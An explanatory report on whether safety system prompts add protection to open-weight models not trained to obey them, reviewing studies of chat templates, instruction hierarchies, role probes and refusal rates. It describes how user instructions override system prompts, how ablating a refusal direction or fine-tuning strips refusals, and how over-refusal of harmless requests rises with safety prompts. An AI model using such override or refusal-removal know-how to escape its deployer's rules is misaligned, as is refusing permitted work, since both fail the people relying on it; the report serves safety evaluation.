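# How much safety a system prompt can add to models that were not trained to obey it

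## What is a system prompt, and when has a model been trained to obey one?

A system prompt is text that a chatbot's operator puts before a conversation to set the language model's role and rules. Users usually don't see it. An airline might use one to keep its assistant on the subject of bookings. A safety prompt is a system prompt, or part of one, that tells the model to avoid or refuse harmful requests. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) includes a four-sentence safety prompt for the model it introduces. One of the sentences is "Avoid harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content."

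The publisher of a model releases its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. The publisher may be the original developer, such as Google or Mistral AI, or someone who has altered another developer's model. The deployer puts the model in front of users and writes its system prompt. When a deployer rents a model that the developer still runs, the developer can keep its own rules above the deployer's. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes this as a stack, with the developer's baseline rules at the top, the deployer's instructions below them and the user's saved preferences at the bottom. Downloading the weights removes most of the top layer. The publisher can ship a default system prompt with the model, as Meta did with Llama 2, but the deployer can switch it off with one line of code. The effects of training remain in the weights,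 though further training can change them too.

Definitions of the system prompt often include a claim about its authority. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), for example, defines system prompts as directives that take precedence over what the user types. That definition fits models whose developers trained them to give the system prompt precedence. Many downloadable models never had this training or have lost it, so testing is needed to find out whether they give the system prompt precedence.

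### How a conversation reaches the model

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word), predicts the next one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. In a chat, the deployer's software starts with a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant), and joins them into one such sequence with a chat template. The template is a fixed format that uses special tokens to mark where each message begins or ends and which role it has.

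*Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which runs the main download site for open models, gives an example in which the system prompt is "You are a friendly chatbot who always responds in the style of a pirate" and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model receives both messages as a single sequence of tokens. The sequence starts with a marker for the system role, the system prompt and a token that closes the message, followed by a marker for the user role, the question and another closing token. It ends with a marker for the assistant role. The model continues from there, and in the example it explains, as a pirate, that helicopters aren't food. If the software leaves off the last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

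Nothing in a language model's architecture enforces the roles. Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, an older version of the guide, states that language models "do not intrinsically have special handling for roles". A model has no equivalent of the permission check that an operating system makes before running a user's command. The system message and the user's message pass through the same layers, and the role markers are just more tokens in the sequence. Any special weight the model gives to text after a system marker comes from training.

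Each developer chooses its own markers. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models built on the same Mistral base model. Mistral's own version brackets each user message, while Zephyr, built by a different team, labels each speaker. In ChatML, a widely used format, the role is written after an opening marker and can be any word. In the first Mistral models, the markers were ordinary strings of characters, according to Mistral AI's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates*. The company later turned them into reserved tokens with their own ID numbers. With reserved tokens, the software can prevent users from creating a real marker by typing it out, but the tokens don't make the model rank one message above another.

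### From base model to fine-tune

A downloadable model has usually gone through two or three rounds of training before a deployer gets it. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. The resulting base model can continue a document, but nobody has yet trained it to follow instructions or refuse them. Publishers tend to disclose this in the model card, the description they post alongside the weights. Mistral AI warns in its *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1* that the model has no moderation mechanisms because it is a pretrained base model.

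The developer then trains the base model on example conversations. Often a stage of reinforcement learning follows, in which the model writes answers and the training rewards the better ones. The result is an instruct model, which follows instructions and holds a conversation. Developers put very different amounts of work into this step. Jiang and colleagues made Mistral 7B Instruct by fine-tuning the base model only on public instruction datasets, and presented it as a simple demonstration that the base model is easy to fine-tune.

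Because the weights are public, other people can train the model further to produce what is called a fine-tune. Some fine-tuners start from the base model and do the instruction training themselves, as Zephyr's developers did. Others start from the instruct model and adapt it to a particular subject, language or taste.

Pre-training isn't designed to teach a model to prioritise system messages, but instruction tuning or a later fine-tune can. If the training conversations include system messages, the model can learn that these messages affect the answer. For it to learn that they override user messages, some conversations must also include a user message that conflicts with the system message, and the training must favour the answer that follows the system message.

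A trained ranking of this sort is usually called an instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the company's order, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, tool. "Developer" means the business that builds a product on the model, and "tool" means text returned by, for example, a web search. The model should follow a lower source only where it doesn't conflict with a higher one.

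### Influence and authority

A system prompt has influence if it changes the model's answers, and authority if the model still follows it when the user asks for the opposite. The pirate example shows only influence, because the user's request didn't conflict with the system prompt.

OpenAI illustrates authority with the example of a maths tutor. The developer's message tells the model to help the user without giving away the answer. The user enters x² + 2x + 1 = 0 and asks for just the answer. One model replies that x = −1. The other starts to factor the equation and asks what value would make the result zero. The developer's instruction had authority only over the second model. But the first model might have tutored well whenever students asked for help without pushing for the solution, so a deployer who tested it only with such students could have missed the problem.

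Safety prompts make the distinction harder to apply. Any harmful request already conflicts with a safety prompt, because the user wants something the deployer has told the model to withhold. That conflict is mild compared with one where the user orders the model to disregard its earlier instructions, and a model can follow the safety prompt in the first case but not in the second.

Many instruct models refuse harmful requests because of their training, whatever the system prompt contains. For example, *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*, Mistral AI's announcement of a model whose weights came out in October 2026, credits "built-in guardrails" for a refusal rate of 96.6% on malicious cybersecurity requests. If a deployer added a safety prompt to that model and counted refusals, most of them would come from those guardrails. Measuring the prompt's effect requires running the same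 requests with and without it.

Jiang and colleagues tested their safety prompt without that comparison. With the prompt in place, the model declined all 175 unsafe questions they gave it. This is a striking result for an early instruct model that, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B Instruct v01*, has no moderation mechanisms. But they give no figure for the same questions without the prompt, so it's unclear how much the prompt contributed. The public datasets may have already taught the model to refuse some unsafe questions. Jiang and colleagues also don't describe any attempt to argue the model out of its instructions. The result is therefore at most evidence that the prompt influenced the model.

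In this report, a refusal is an answer in which the model declines to do what the user asked, and over-refusal is refusing a harmless request. Jiang and colleagues found an example when they asked two models how to kill a process, which is the ordinary term for stopping a program on a Linux computer. Llama 2 13B Chat, running with its own recommended system prompt, declined on the grounds that it would be unethical to harm processes. Without the prompt, it answered correctly. Mistral 7B Instruct answered correctly with or without a system prompt.

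The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, or of deliberate attempts to trick the model, that get a harmful answer. Lower is safer, but a model that refuses everything scores zero, so the rate means little without a measure of over-refusal. One training pitfall OpenAI lists is that models can learn to look safe by refusing benign requests as well. The attack success rate is also not just one minus the refusal rate, because a weak model may respond to a harmful request with an answer too muddled to be harmful.

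### Three kinds of model that lack the training

Base models are the simplest case, because they have not been trained to follow instructions, let alone rank them. A deployer can still write a system prompt for one and even wrap it in a chat template. A deployer can also easily choose a base model by accident. Google publishes its open Gemma 4 models in pretrained and instruction-tuned variants, and their names on the download site differ only by an "it" at the end.

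The training or template of some instruct models had little or no place for system messages. The early Gemma models are the clearest example, because Google documented the gap. An early edition of Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* states that the company used no system instructions in either supervised fine-tuning (the training on example conversations) or reinforcement learning from human feedback. The template had markers only for the user and the model. A later edition repeats that there is no system role and advises deployers to put their rules at the top of the first user message. Google expected this to work because the model could generally follow instructions. That is a reason to expect the rules to influence the model, but they arrive in the same turn as the user's request, and no marker indicates which should take priority.

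Mistral's first instruct models worked the same way. Mistral AI acknowledges that those releases had no specific method for system prompts. By default, its software put the deployer's text before the first user message, separated by two line breaks. The standard template, as Mistral AI's *Tokenization* shows, instead raised an error for any role other than user and assistant. On the download page for Mixtral, another early Mistral model, the user sam-kap complained in *The chat template doesn't support a system prompt* that this kept open-source deployments from including a system prompt at all.

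The evidence is less direct for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek recommended that deployers avoid adding a system prompt and put all instructions in the user prompt. It gave this advice as a way to get the expected performance, and we can't tell from the recommendation what was in the training data. Still, a deployer who follows it puts rules and requests in one message, as early Gemma and Mistral deployers did.

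All three companies have since added or strengthened support for system prompts. DeepSeek's next version of R1 came with a one-line notice, reproduced in NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-R1-0528*, that it now supports a system prompt. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* introduces a marker for system instructions, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* lists "native support" for the system role. Mistral AI made the change earlier, in its *Model Card for Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411*, where it thanked users for their feedback on system prompts and announced stronger support, with dedicated markers around the text. Its *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, from December 2025, and *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603*, from 2026, both list strong adherence to system prompts as a feature.

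These are real improvements, but deployers should read the wording carefully. "Support" means that the template has a slot for the system prompt and, presumably, that the training data used it. "Adherence" suggests that the model follows the prompt's instructions. Neither word establishes what the model does when a user asks for the opposite, which is what an instruction hierarchy is for. A recent model may well have had that training, but a line in a feature list is weak evidence of it.

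The last group is fine-tunes that weakened or removed something the parent model had learned. Sometimes this is deliberate, as in an uncensored model, which its publisher has openly trained or edited to remove refusals. In other cases the loss is a side effect, for instance when a fine-tuner trains on thousands of conversations that contain no system messages and no refusals. A fine-tune can lose the habit of refusing harmful requests without losing the habit of giving the system prompt priority, or the reverse. An uncensored model that still follows instructions well might therefore follow an instruction to refuse.

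A fine-tuned model can differ from its parent in how it should be prompted. DeepSeek's R1 series includes smaller models made by training existing Llama and Qwen models on R1's output. The Llama and Qwen templates have a system role, but DeepSeek advised against using system prompts with any model in the R1 series. A deployer who set up the smaller models based on what was known about Llama or Qwen would have gone against that advice.

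Deployers can't tell which group a downloaded model belongs to from its template, because a template is a formatting script that anyone can edit. Hugging Face's older guide showed how to rename the system marker in a model's template and upload the result in four lines of code. At that time, its software also applied the ChatML template to any model that had neither its own template nor one for its model class, and ChatML accepts a system message whether or not the model saw one in training. Early Mistral templates at least raised an error when given a system message. If a template accepts the deployer's safety prompt without an error, it may still be passing the prompt to a model that has never seen a system message.

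## Why does a prompt affect a model that was never trained to obey it?

A language model predicts its reply from the text it is given, including any safety prompt, so the prompt changes the prediction whether or not anyone trained the model to obey it.

A base model's training corpus contains interviews, customer-service transcripts, forum rules, fiction and, in recent years, probably some conversations with chatbots. When one of these texts opens by describing a careful, law-abiding assistant, that assistant is more likely to refuse a criminal request later on. A model has to learn this pattern to predict the corpus well. So if a deployer puts a safety prompt before a harmful request, the model gives more probability to "Sorry" as the first word of the reply and less to "Sure". Each word becomes context for the next, and a reply that starts as an apology usually continues as one.

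*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this process in terms of characters. In pre-training, the model learns to imitate many real people and fictional characters. If the input is a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, the most probable continuation is something such an assistant would write. Developers have made rudimentary chatbots from base models this way, for instance by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. Later training refines the assistant character, but on this account the model still predicts what the character would write next. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives the idea some support. It reports that a pattern of internal activity tied to assistant-like behaviour in chat models also exists in pre-trained models, where it promotes characters such as consultants and coaches. Marks and colleagues are unsure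 how fully the account explains finished AI assistants. It needs the fewest assumptions for base models, which only predict text.

### The prompt as a change in odds

Bayes' rule makes the account more exact. Let s be the safety prompt and u the user's request. Then:

odds(refuse | s, u) = odds(refuse | u) × P(s | u, refuse) / P(s | u, comply)

A system prompt multiplies the odds that a model refuses a request by a ratio. In the kind of text the model learned from, this ratio is the share of refusals of similar requests that come with a similar prompt, divided by the share of compliant responses that do. A real model only approximates these quantities.

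Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses a request one time in five, so the odds of refusal are 1 to 4. If the safety prompt is twelve times as common with refusals as with compliance, the odds become 3 to 1, and the model refuses 75% of the time. If the user then adds a message of a kind that is twelve times as common with compliance as with refusals, the odds fall back to 1 to 4.

In this calculation, each piece of text affects the output according to what it tended to appear with in training. The deployer's text does not rank above the user's unless the model has been trained in an instruction hierarchy.

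### Instructions work through learned associations

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested the role of association by editing a model's training data. "Think step by step" is a well-known instruction that improves models' answers to maths problems. The researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout a 10-billion-token training mix and trained the base model Olmo-3-7B on the result. With "Think duck duck goose" in the prompt, the model solved 17% of the problems in a maths test, against 6% for a model trained on the unedited text. With "Think step by step", the model trained on the edited text solved 15%. The nonsense phrase had become about as effective as the real instruction because it had replaced "step by step" in the training text.

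The experiment shows that an instruction can take effect purely because of the text it used to appear beside. It doesn't show that a safety prompt's wording is arbitrary, because a safety prompt is longer and the model can make more use of what its words mean.

The same team also measured how the first few tokens of an answer affect the rest. They supplied the opening of the answer to 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests and let Olmo-3-7B continue. After "I'm sorry", the model refused requests of both kinds, including harmless ones such as how to stop a Python process. Two other openings contained "Okay" and differed only in punctuation and spacing, but the model gave harmful answers to 42.4% of the unsafe requests after one and 0.2% after the other. A system prompt doesn't fix the opening of a reply, but it can make some openings more likely, and small changes in the opening can have large effects.

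A prompt can increase refusals without mentioning safety. A comment below Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues' *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (2024) describes a test of Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public text collection. With only labels for the user and assistant, the model refused 13% of harmful requests. It refused 100% when the commenter added a short introduction describing a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". Some of these were what Kissane and colleagues call incompetent refusals, in which the model responds that it doesn't understand or can't help. An informal check in a comment is weak evidence, but the result is what we would expect from the conditioning account. Another commenter pointed out that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant".

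### Safety prompts push towards refusal

A prompt can make refusals more likely only if the model can already produce them, and many base models can. Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests, without a system prompt, to three base models and their chat versions (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B). The base models refused 48% of the requests on average and the chat models 90%. Modern pre-training data may contain chatbot output, which would explain some of the base models' refusals, but LLaMA 1 still refused about half the requests even though almost all its training text predates ChatGPT. Refusal rates vary a lot between models and test formats. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured 21% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 98% for the instruct version.

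Researchers have also looked for refusal inside the models. At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) subtracts a chat model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. The difference is a direction in this space, and pushing the model's activations along it makes the model refuse even harmless requests. In the corresponding base models, activations also line up with this direction on harmful requests but not on harmless ones.

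A base model seems to have enough of a refusal mechanism for a prompt to act on, and later training adds a good deal to it. Kissane and colleagues made base models refuse more by adding the chat model's refusal direction, which suggests that some of the mechanism exists before later training. Results from Du and colleagues suggest that later training does more than strengthen it. Removing the instruct model's own refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B Instruct cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, whereas removing the direction found in the base model left them at 95%.

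Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, studied how safety prompts change these activations. They wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs that share a verb, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They gave the questions to eight 7-billion-parameter chat models, with no safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts, and examined the activations at the last token of the input. Without a safety prompt, harmful and harmless questions already formed largely separate groups. The safety prompts moved both groups in similar directions, usually towards the region where the model refuses more, and didn't noticeably widen the gap between them.

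The models' behaviour changed accordingly. The first version of Mistral 7B Instruct was one of the eight models, so Zheng and colleagues supplied the comparison that Jiang and colleagues had left out. The model complied with 65% of the harmful questions without a prompt, 31% with Mistral's own safety prompt, and 20% with Llama 2's. This is a large effect for a model whose template had no slot for a system message, but it is well short of the perfect score that Jiang and colleagues reported. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) examined only behaviour and similarly found that system prompts mainly changed how ready models were to refuse. Zheng and colleagues deliberately left out base models because they considered these poor at both helping and refusing, so the shift in activations is established only for chat models.

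### Text counts as a system prompt largely because it comes first

A model could also use the role markers in the chat template to give the deployer's words more weight. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a model's activations, to test whether models track roles in this way.

System prompts and user messages differ in style as well as in their markers, so a probe trained on real chats could learn to detect either. To remove the difference in style, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in the markers for five roles: system, user, the model's reasoning, its answer, and tool output. Because the words were the same in all five versions, the probes could learn only how the markers affect the activations.

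They then applied the probes to real conversations in four models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they put tool markers around text that users had written, the probes still gave it a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, so the style of the text affected the result more than the markers did.

Position was the dominant cue for system prompts. Ye and colleagues stripped the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly marked, at the hundredth token. Unmarked text at the start scored close to 100% as system text, and the score fell almost steadily with distance from the start. The real system prompt scored about 5%, about the same as the unmarked text just before it. Even when the system prompt came first, its score dropped quickly with each token, so rules near the end of a long prompt may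 register less as system text than those at the top.

This helps explain why several teams that swapped instructions between the system message and the user message found that models often behaved the same. Ye and colleagues' explanation is that models treat early text as system text whatever its marker, so the swap makes little difference. Position probably became such a strong cue because system messages nearly always come first in training conversations. If this holds for other models, deployers of early Gemma and Mistral models lost less than one might think by having to put their rules at the top of the first user message.

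The probe scores also help predict behaviour. Ye and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b 160 prompts in which the system and user messages conflicted, and measured how system-like and how user-like its activations were before it wrote anything. The ratio of the two predicted whether the user's instruction would win, with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length. AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a random case where the user wins above a random case where the system prompt wins, and guessing gives 0.5. So role perception explains some of the overrides but leaves many unexplained. All the results on system prompts come from this one model, and Ye and colleagues warn that training on system prompts differs greatly between models.

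### The user's instruction can win even when the conflict is visible inside the model

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, separated the effect of a system message from the effect of coming first. They wrote 41 pairs of instructions that a model can't follow at the same time, such as answering in JSON (a data format) and answering in plain English. A program checked which instruction each answer followed. They tested eight instruct models under four conditions:

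| Condition | System message | User message |
|---|---|---|
| A | One instruction | Task only |
| B | None | One instruction and the task |
| C | One instruction | The opposite instruction and the task |
| D | None | Both instructions and the task |

In conditions A and B, where nothing contradicted the instruction, every model followed it at least 94% of the time. In condition C, where there was a conflict, the share of answers that followed the system message ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96% for the most obedient model. All the models were able to carry out the system message's instruction, so this range comes from differences in how they handled the conflict.

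Comparing C with D shows what the separate system message adds, since D puts the same two instructions in a single user message. Moving the rule from the top of the user message into the system message raised compliance with it by 45 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B, 20 for gpt-oss-20b and 19 for Gemma-4-E4B. It made almost no difference for Gemma-4-E2B or for Gemma-3-27B, whose template merges the system text into the user's turn anyway. It lowered compliance by 15 to 29 points for Qwen2.5-7B and two Llama models.

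The gpt-oss-20b result qualifies what Ye and colleagues found in the same model. If only position mattered, the system message should have added nothing in condition C. Ye and colleagues placed their marked prompt in the middle of a shuffled conversation, where a system message rarely appears, and the marker may well have more effect in its usual place.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes predicted which of the conflicting instructions the model would follow with 97% accuracy (averaged over the two outcomes). Some conflicts nearly always go the same way, and a classifier given only which instructions were in conflict and how they were phrased reached 80%. The activations therefore contain additional information about the outcome. The best probes for Qwen2.5-7B and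 gpt-oss-20b reached 95% and 93%, but they used tokens from the answer, so they are weaker evidence that the outcome is determined before the model starts answering.

When the system and user messages conflict, Llama-3.1-8B follows the user nine times out of ten, even though its activations clearly reflect the conflict. This signal has some causal effect on behavior, since adding a vector to the activations at one layer raised compliance with the system message from 13% to 53% on four of the conflicts. All 41 conflicts concern format, style or similar surface features. When a user requests dangerous information, the model's refusal training, if it has had any, also affects the response, so the model might weigh the two messages differently.

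### How deeply a safety prompt alters the computation

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how much of a model's processing a system prompt changes. They ran 100 questions through 17 instruct models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, with and without each of 20 system prompts. At every layer they compared the two sets of activations using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that is 1 when the tokens' activations have the same geometric arrangement in both sets. They counted a layer as altered if its score fell below 0.95.

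Prompts that gave the model a persona, such as a Shakespearean actor, altered 50.3% of layers on average, and prompts about format altered 44.5%. Safety prompts altered 7.3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 4.9% for near-empty prompts such as "You are an AI." Yet in the 14 models where Usama and Chang trained probes, the probes identified the prompt's category at every layer, with an average accuracy of 97.8%. They conclude that safety prompts are easy to get around because models register them without acting on them deeply.

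The measurements are useful, but there is good reason to doubt that conclusion, because the 100 questions were general ones about facts, reasoning and writing. A persona prompt should change every answer, but a safety prompt should barely change answers to ordinary questions. We would therefore expect small changes on harmless questions even from a model that obeyed its safety prompt perfectly.

The similarity score is also badly suited to detecting the kind of change Zheng and colleagues observed. The calculation first subtracts the average activation across tokens. If a safety prompt shifted every token of the question the same distance towards refusal, this step would remove the shift and the score would stay at 1. Usama and Chang also found that a prompt telling the model it has no restrictions alters almost exactly the same layers as the safety prompts do, with a correlation of 0.997.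 The two kinds of prompt could still shift activations in opposite directions, because the score measures the size of the changes, not their direction. Their test of whether the altered layers matter for behaviour used only coding tasks.

A safety prompt leaves most of the model's processing of an ordinary question unchanged. This is consistent with a modest push towards refusal. Finding out whether that push is easy to overcome would require tests with harmful requests.

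### Influence should be common and authority rare

In all three studies of internals, the content of a system prompt reaches the activations, but the researchers explain the weakness differently. Ye and colleagues attribute it to how the model represents roles. Balp-Straffon and colleagues find that the conflict between the system prompt and the user can be read from the activations, but that the user's side often wins. Usama and Chang say the change the prompt makes is too shallow. The first two explanations can both be right, since a model may represent who wrote what unclearly and also give too little weight to what it does represent. The evidence for the third is weaker where safety is concerned. All three teams used models with chat or instruction training, so the explanation for base models rests on behaviour and on the experiments with edited training data.

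The conditioning account predicts that system prompts will influence nearly any competent language model. The training data only has to include text that resembles the prompt alongside the desired kind of reply, which is easily true for polite refusals by an assistant. Learning to give the system message authority requires examples where it conflicts with other instructions and the reply follows the system message, and ordinary text has few of these. A story about a guard who refuses to be persuaded might come close, but a model would have to generalize from it to system messages on its own.

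Balp-Straffon and colleagues' results fit this account. All eight models followed an uncontested system instruction, but only three gave it extra weight for being in the system message. These were instruct models, some of them recent, so the proportion should be lower among base models and fine-tuned models that were never trained on conflicting instructions. It would count strongly against the account if a base model with no such training followed a rule despite a direct contradiction, and did so clearly more often when the rule was in the system message than when it was at the top of the user's message.

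## Does a safety prompt improve a model's judgement, or only make it refuse more?

A safety prompt mostly makes the model refuse more. Zheng and colleagues' work on chat models suggests this, since safety prompts moved the models' internal representations of both harmful and harmless questions towards refusal. Checking this against behaviour requires two separate measures, because a refusal count combines how well a model tells unsafe requests from safe ones with how readily it refuses any request.

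### Hits, false alarms and the refusal threshold

Signal detection theory, a long-established tool in psychology, separates better judgement from a greater tendency to refuse. It applies to any task of picking out a signal among distractions, such as finding tumours in scans. A radiologist who flags more scans will catch more tumours, but that alone doesn't make them better at reading scans. Here, unsafe requests are the signal, and refusing a request corresponds to flagging a scan.

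The hit rate, H, is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses. The false alarm rate, FA, is the share of safe requests that it refuses, in other words its rate of over-refusal. Two formulas turn these rates into discriminability, d' ("d-prime"), and the refusal criterion, c:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

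The formulas assume that each request has some level of apparent danger to the model, and that the model refuses any request above a threshold. The levels for safe requests form one bell curve, and those for unsafe requests form another of the same width, centred higher on the scale. d' is the distance between the centres of the two curves, so a model with a d' of 0 can't tell safe requests from unsafe ones. c is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the two centres. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

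Suppose a model refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones. Its d' is 1 − (−1) = 2, and its c is 0. The deployer adds a safety prompt, and the rates rise to 98% and 50%. Its d' is still about 2, but its c has fallen to about −1, so the model refuses more requests of both kinds without getting better at telling them apart. A test with only unsafe requests would show harmful answers falling from 16% to 2%, but not the increase in refusals of safe requests.

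The function z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, so researchers usually apply the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests before calculating the rate. Also, d' describes refusals, not recognition. If a model detected the danger in every unsafe request but answered anyway, its d' would be 0.

### Different prompts mostly moved the threshold

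In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth applied this theory to 13 instruct models. Ten had open weights, and the other three were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with its own priority:

- answer directly
- refuse unsafe requests
- ask for clarification
- rely on sufficient evidence
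- follow the instruction hierarchy
- treat quoted or retrieved text as untrusted
- give limited, safe help
- analyse harmful text without acting on it

Each family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level. In the refusal family, one of the vague prompts was "Be safety-first when responding." An explicit prompt told the model to refuse requests that directly seek harmful, illegal or abusive actions. The third level, explicit with fallback, added instructions for doubtful cases, such as asking a question when the user's intent is unclear.

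The requests stayed the same while the prompts changed. Of these, 400 came from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and 450 came from *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test suite written to catch over-refusal. *XSTEST* has 250 safe questions that sound unsafe, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe counterparts, such as where to buy a gram of coke. Gupta and Tanwisuth also used 2,520 cases from a third benchmark, IHEval, many with conflicting instructions, but only to study which kinds of response the prompts produced, not to calculate d' and c.

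They then used partial eta squared to estimate how strongly the model, the prompt family and the clarity level affected each measure. This statistic is the variation a factor accounts for, divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. It ranges from 0 to 1.

| Factor | Effect on discriminability (d') | Effect on criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | .914 | .942 |
| Prompt family | .080 | .286 |
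| Clarity | .014 (not significant) | .188 |

The prompt family had a much larger and more consistent effect on c than on d'. Average c was .302 with refusal prompts and .553 with answer prompts, and all 13 models were more inclined to refuse with refusal prompts. The differences in d' were small, and their direction varied between models. Average d' was 2.46 with answer prompts, compared with 2.28 with clarification prompts and 2.25 with evidence prompts, but most other differences between families were not significant.

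Even those differences in d' may partly come from the scoring, which counted any response other than a refusal, including a clarifying question, as a failure to refuse. Clarification prompts raised clarifying questions from 32% to 47% of all responses. A model that asks a suspicious user what they have in mind hasn't yet helped with anything harmful, but the response still lowers its hit rate.

Clearer wording also made models readier to refuse. The average c fell from .506 with vague prompts to .435 with explicit ones and .363 with explicit prompts that included a fallback, even though some of the fallback prompts warned against over-refusal. Average d' was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41 respectively, with no reliable difference. These averages imply that a typical model would refuse about 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones with a vague prompt, and 80% and 5.8% with an explicit prompt that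 included a fallback. A deployer who rewrites a vague prompt in more detail should therefore expect the model to refuse somewhat more often, but not to get better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones.

By contrast, d' varied a lot between models, from about 1 for a distilled model (one trained on a stronger model's output) to about 4. Replacing a model with a newer one can improve discrimination, but doesn't always. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which uses the same two measures to study whether AI agents decline tasks they should leave alone, d' rose from 1.37 for GPT-5.4 to 1.78 for GPT-5.5. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, d' barely changed (1.27 and 1.32), while c rose from .49 to .76.

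The result about prompts depends on labels from an automated judge based on Llama-3.1-8B, which saw the responses but not the requests. One human rater checked 105 responses and agreed with the final labels on 72. The rater agreed on 18 of 21 refusals but only 5 of 27 cases of safe help, where the model declines the harmful part and offers an alternative. Much of this disagreement doesn't affect d' or c, because the judge usually mistook safe help for plain compliance, and both count as non-refusals. But all 105 responses came from the three proprietary models, so no human checked the labels for the models that a deployer can download.

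The analysis of d' and c also used only 28 to 30 XSTest requests for each proprietary model, compared with 850 for the open models. Gupta and Tanwisuth therefore repeated it twice, once on the ten open models alone and once on all 13 models with the same 28 requests. The prompt family had a larger effect on c than on d' both times (.360 against .063, and .215 against .060). The main finding is therefore robust to the uneven samples, although the scores of individual models are not.

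More importantly here, the study included no base models, and Gupta and Tanwisuth left the condition without a system prompt out of their statistical tests, although they did run it. The tests compare prompts only with one another, which helps a deployer choose between wordings but doesn't establish what happens when they add a safety prompt to a model that had none.

### Adding a safety prompt usually costs safe answers too

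Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) came closer to that comparison in *PsychoSafe*. They gave Qwen3.5-27B the XSTest questions with two system prompts. One only called the model a helpful assistant. The other was a long prompt that explained how to turn down sensitive requests supportively and told the model to treat educational questions as ordinary ones. The long prompt raised refusals of unsafe questions from 63.0% to 78.5%, and refusals of safe questions from 12.4% to 24.0%. These rates give a d' of 1.49 with the first prompt and 1.50 with the second, while c falls from .41 to −.04. The long prompt prevented some harmful answers, but the model became no better at telling safe questions from unsafe ones, despite the instruction about educational questions.

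An older comparison had a similar result, but with a larger increase in refusals of harmless requests. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, and selected about 1,000 that at least three leading models refused. They also assembled about 600 harmful requests. Without a system prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 62% of the harmful requests and 13% of the harmless ones. A prompt to be helpful and safe raised these rates by around 35 and 55 percentage points. That leaves d' at roughly 1.4 and moves c from about .4 to about −1.2. These estimates are rough because small errors in a rate close to 100% change them a great deal.

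The safety prompt increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests in all four models that Cui and colleagues tested, but the ratio between the two increases varied. Mistral Large refused around 20 points more of the harmful requests and only around 10 points more of the harmless ones. A deployer may accept that trade-off even if the prompt only lowered the model's threshold for refusing. How many more safe requests the model refuses at a lower threshold depends on where the threshold started and how many safe requests lie close to it. Both benchmarks deliberately include many safe requests near the threshold. Ordinary users ask fewer harmless questions that sound criminal, so over-refusal in real use should be lower than these figures.

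A safety prompt could improve a model's judgement by telling it how to examine a request. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests such a prompt on harmful requests that become apparent only when a model combines information from a long text. The prompt told models to consider the implications of what they had pieced together, and it made all three tested models safer. It also raised refusals of harmless but sensitive questions from 4.7% to 11.7% in gpt-oss-20b and from 2.3% to 13.3% in GPT-5.2. The models may have recognised more of the hidden requests, but it is hard to separate that effect from their greater readiness to refuse.

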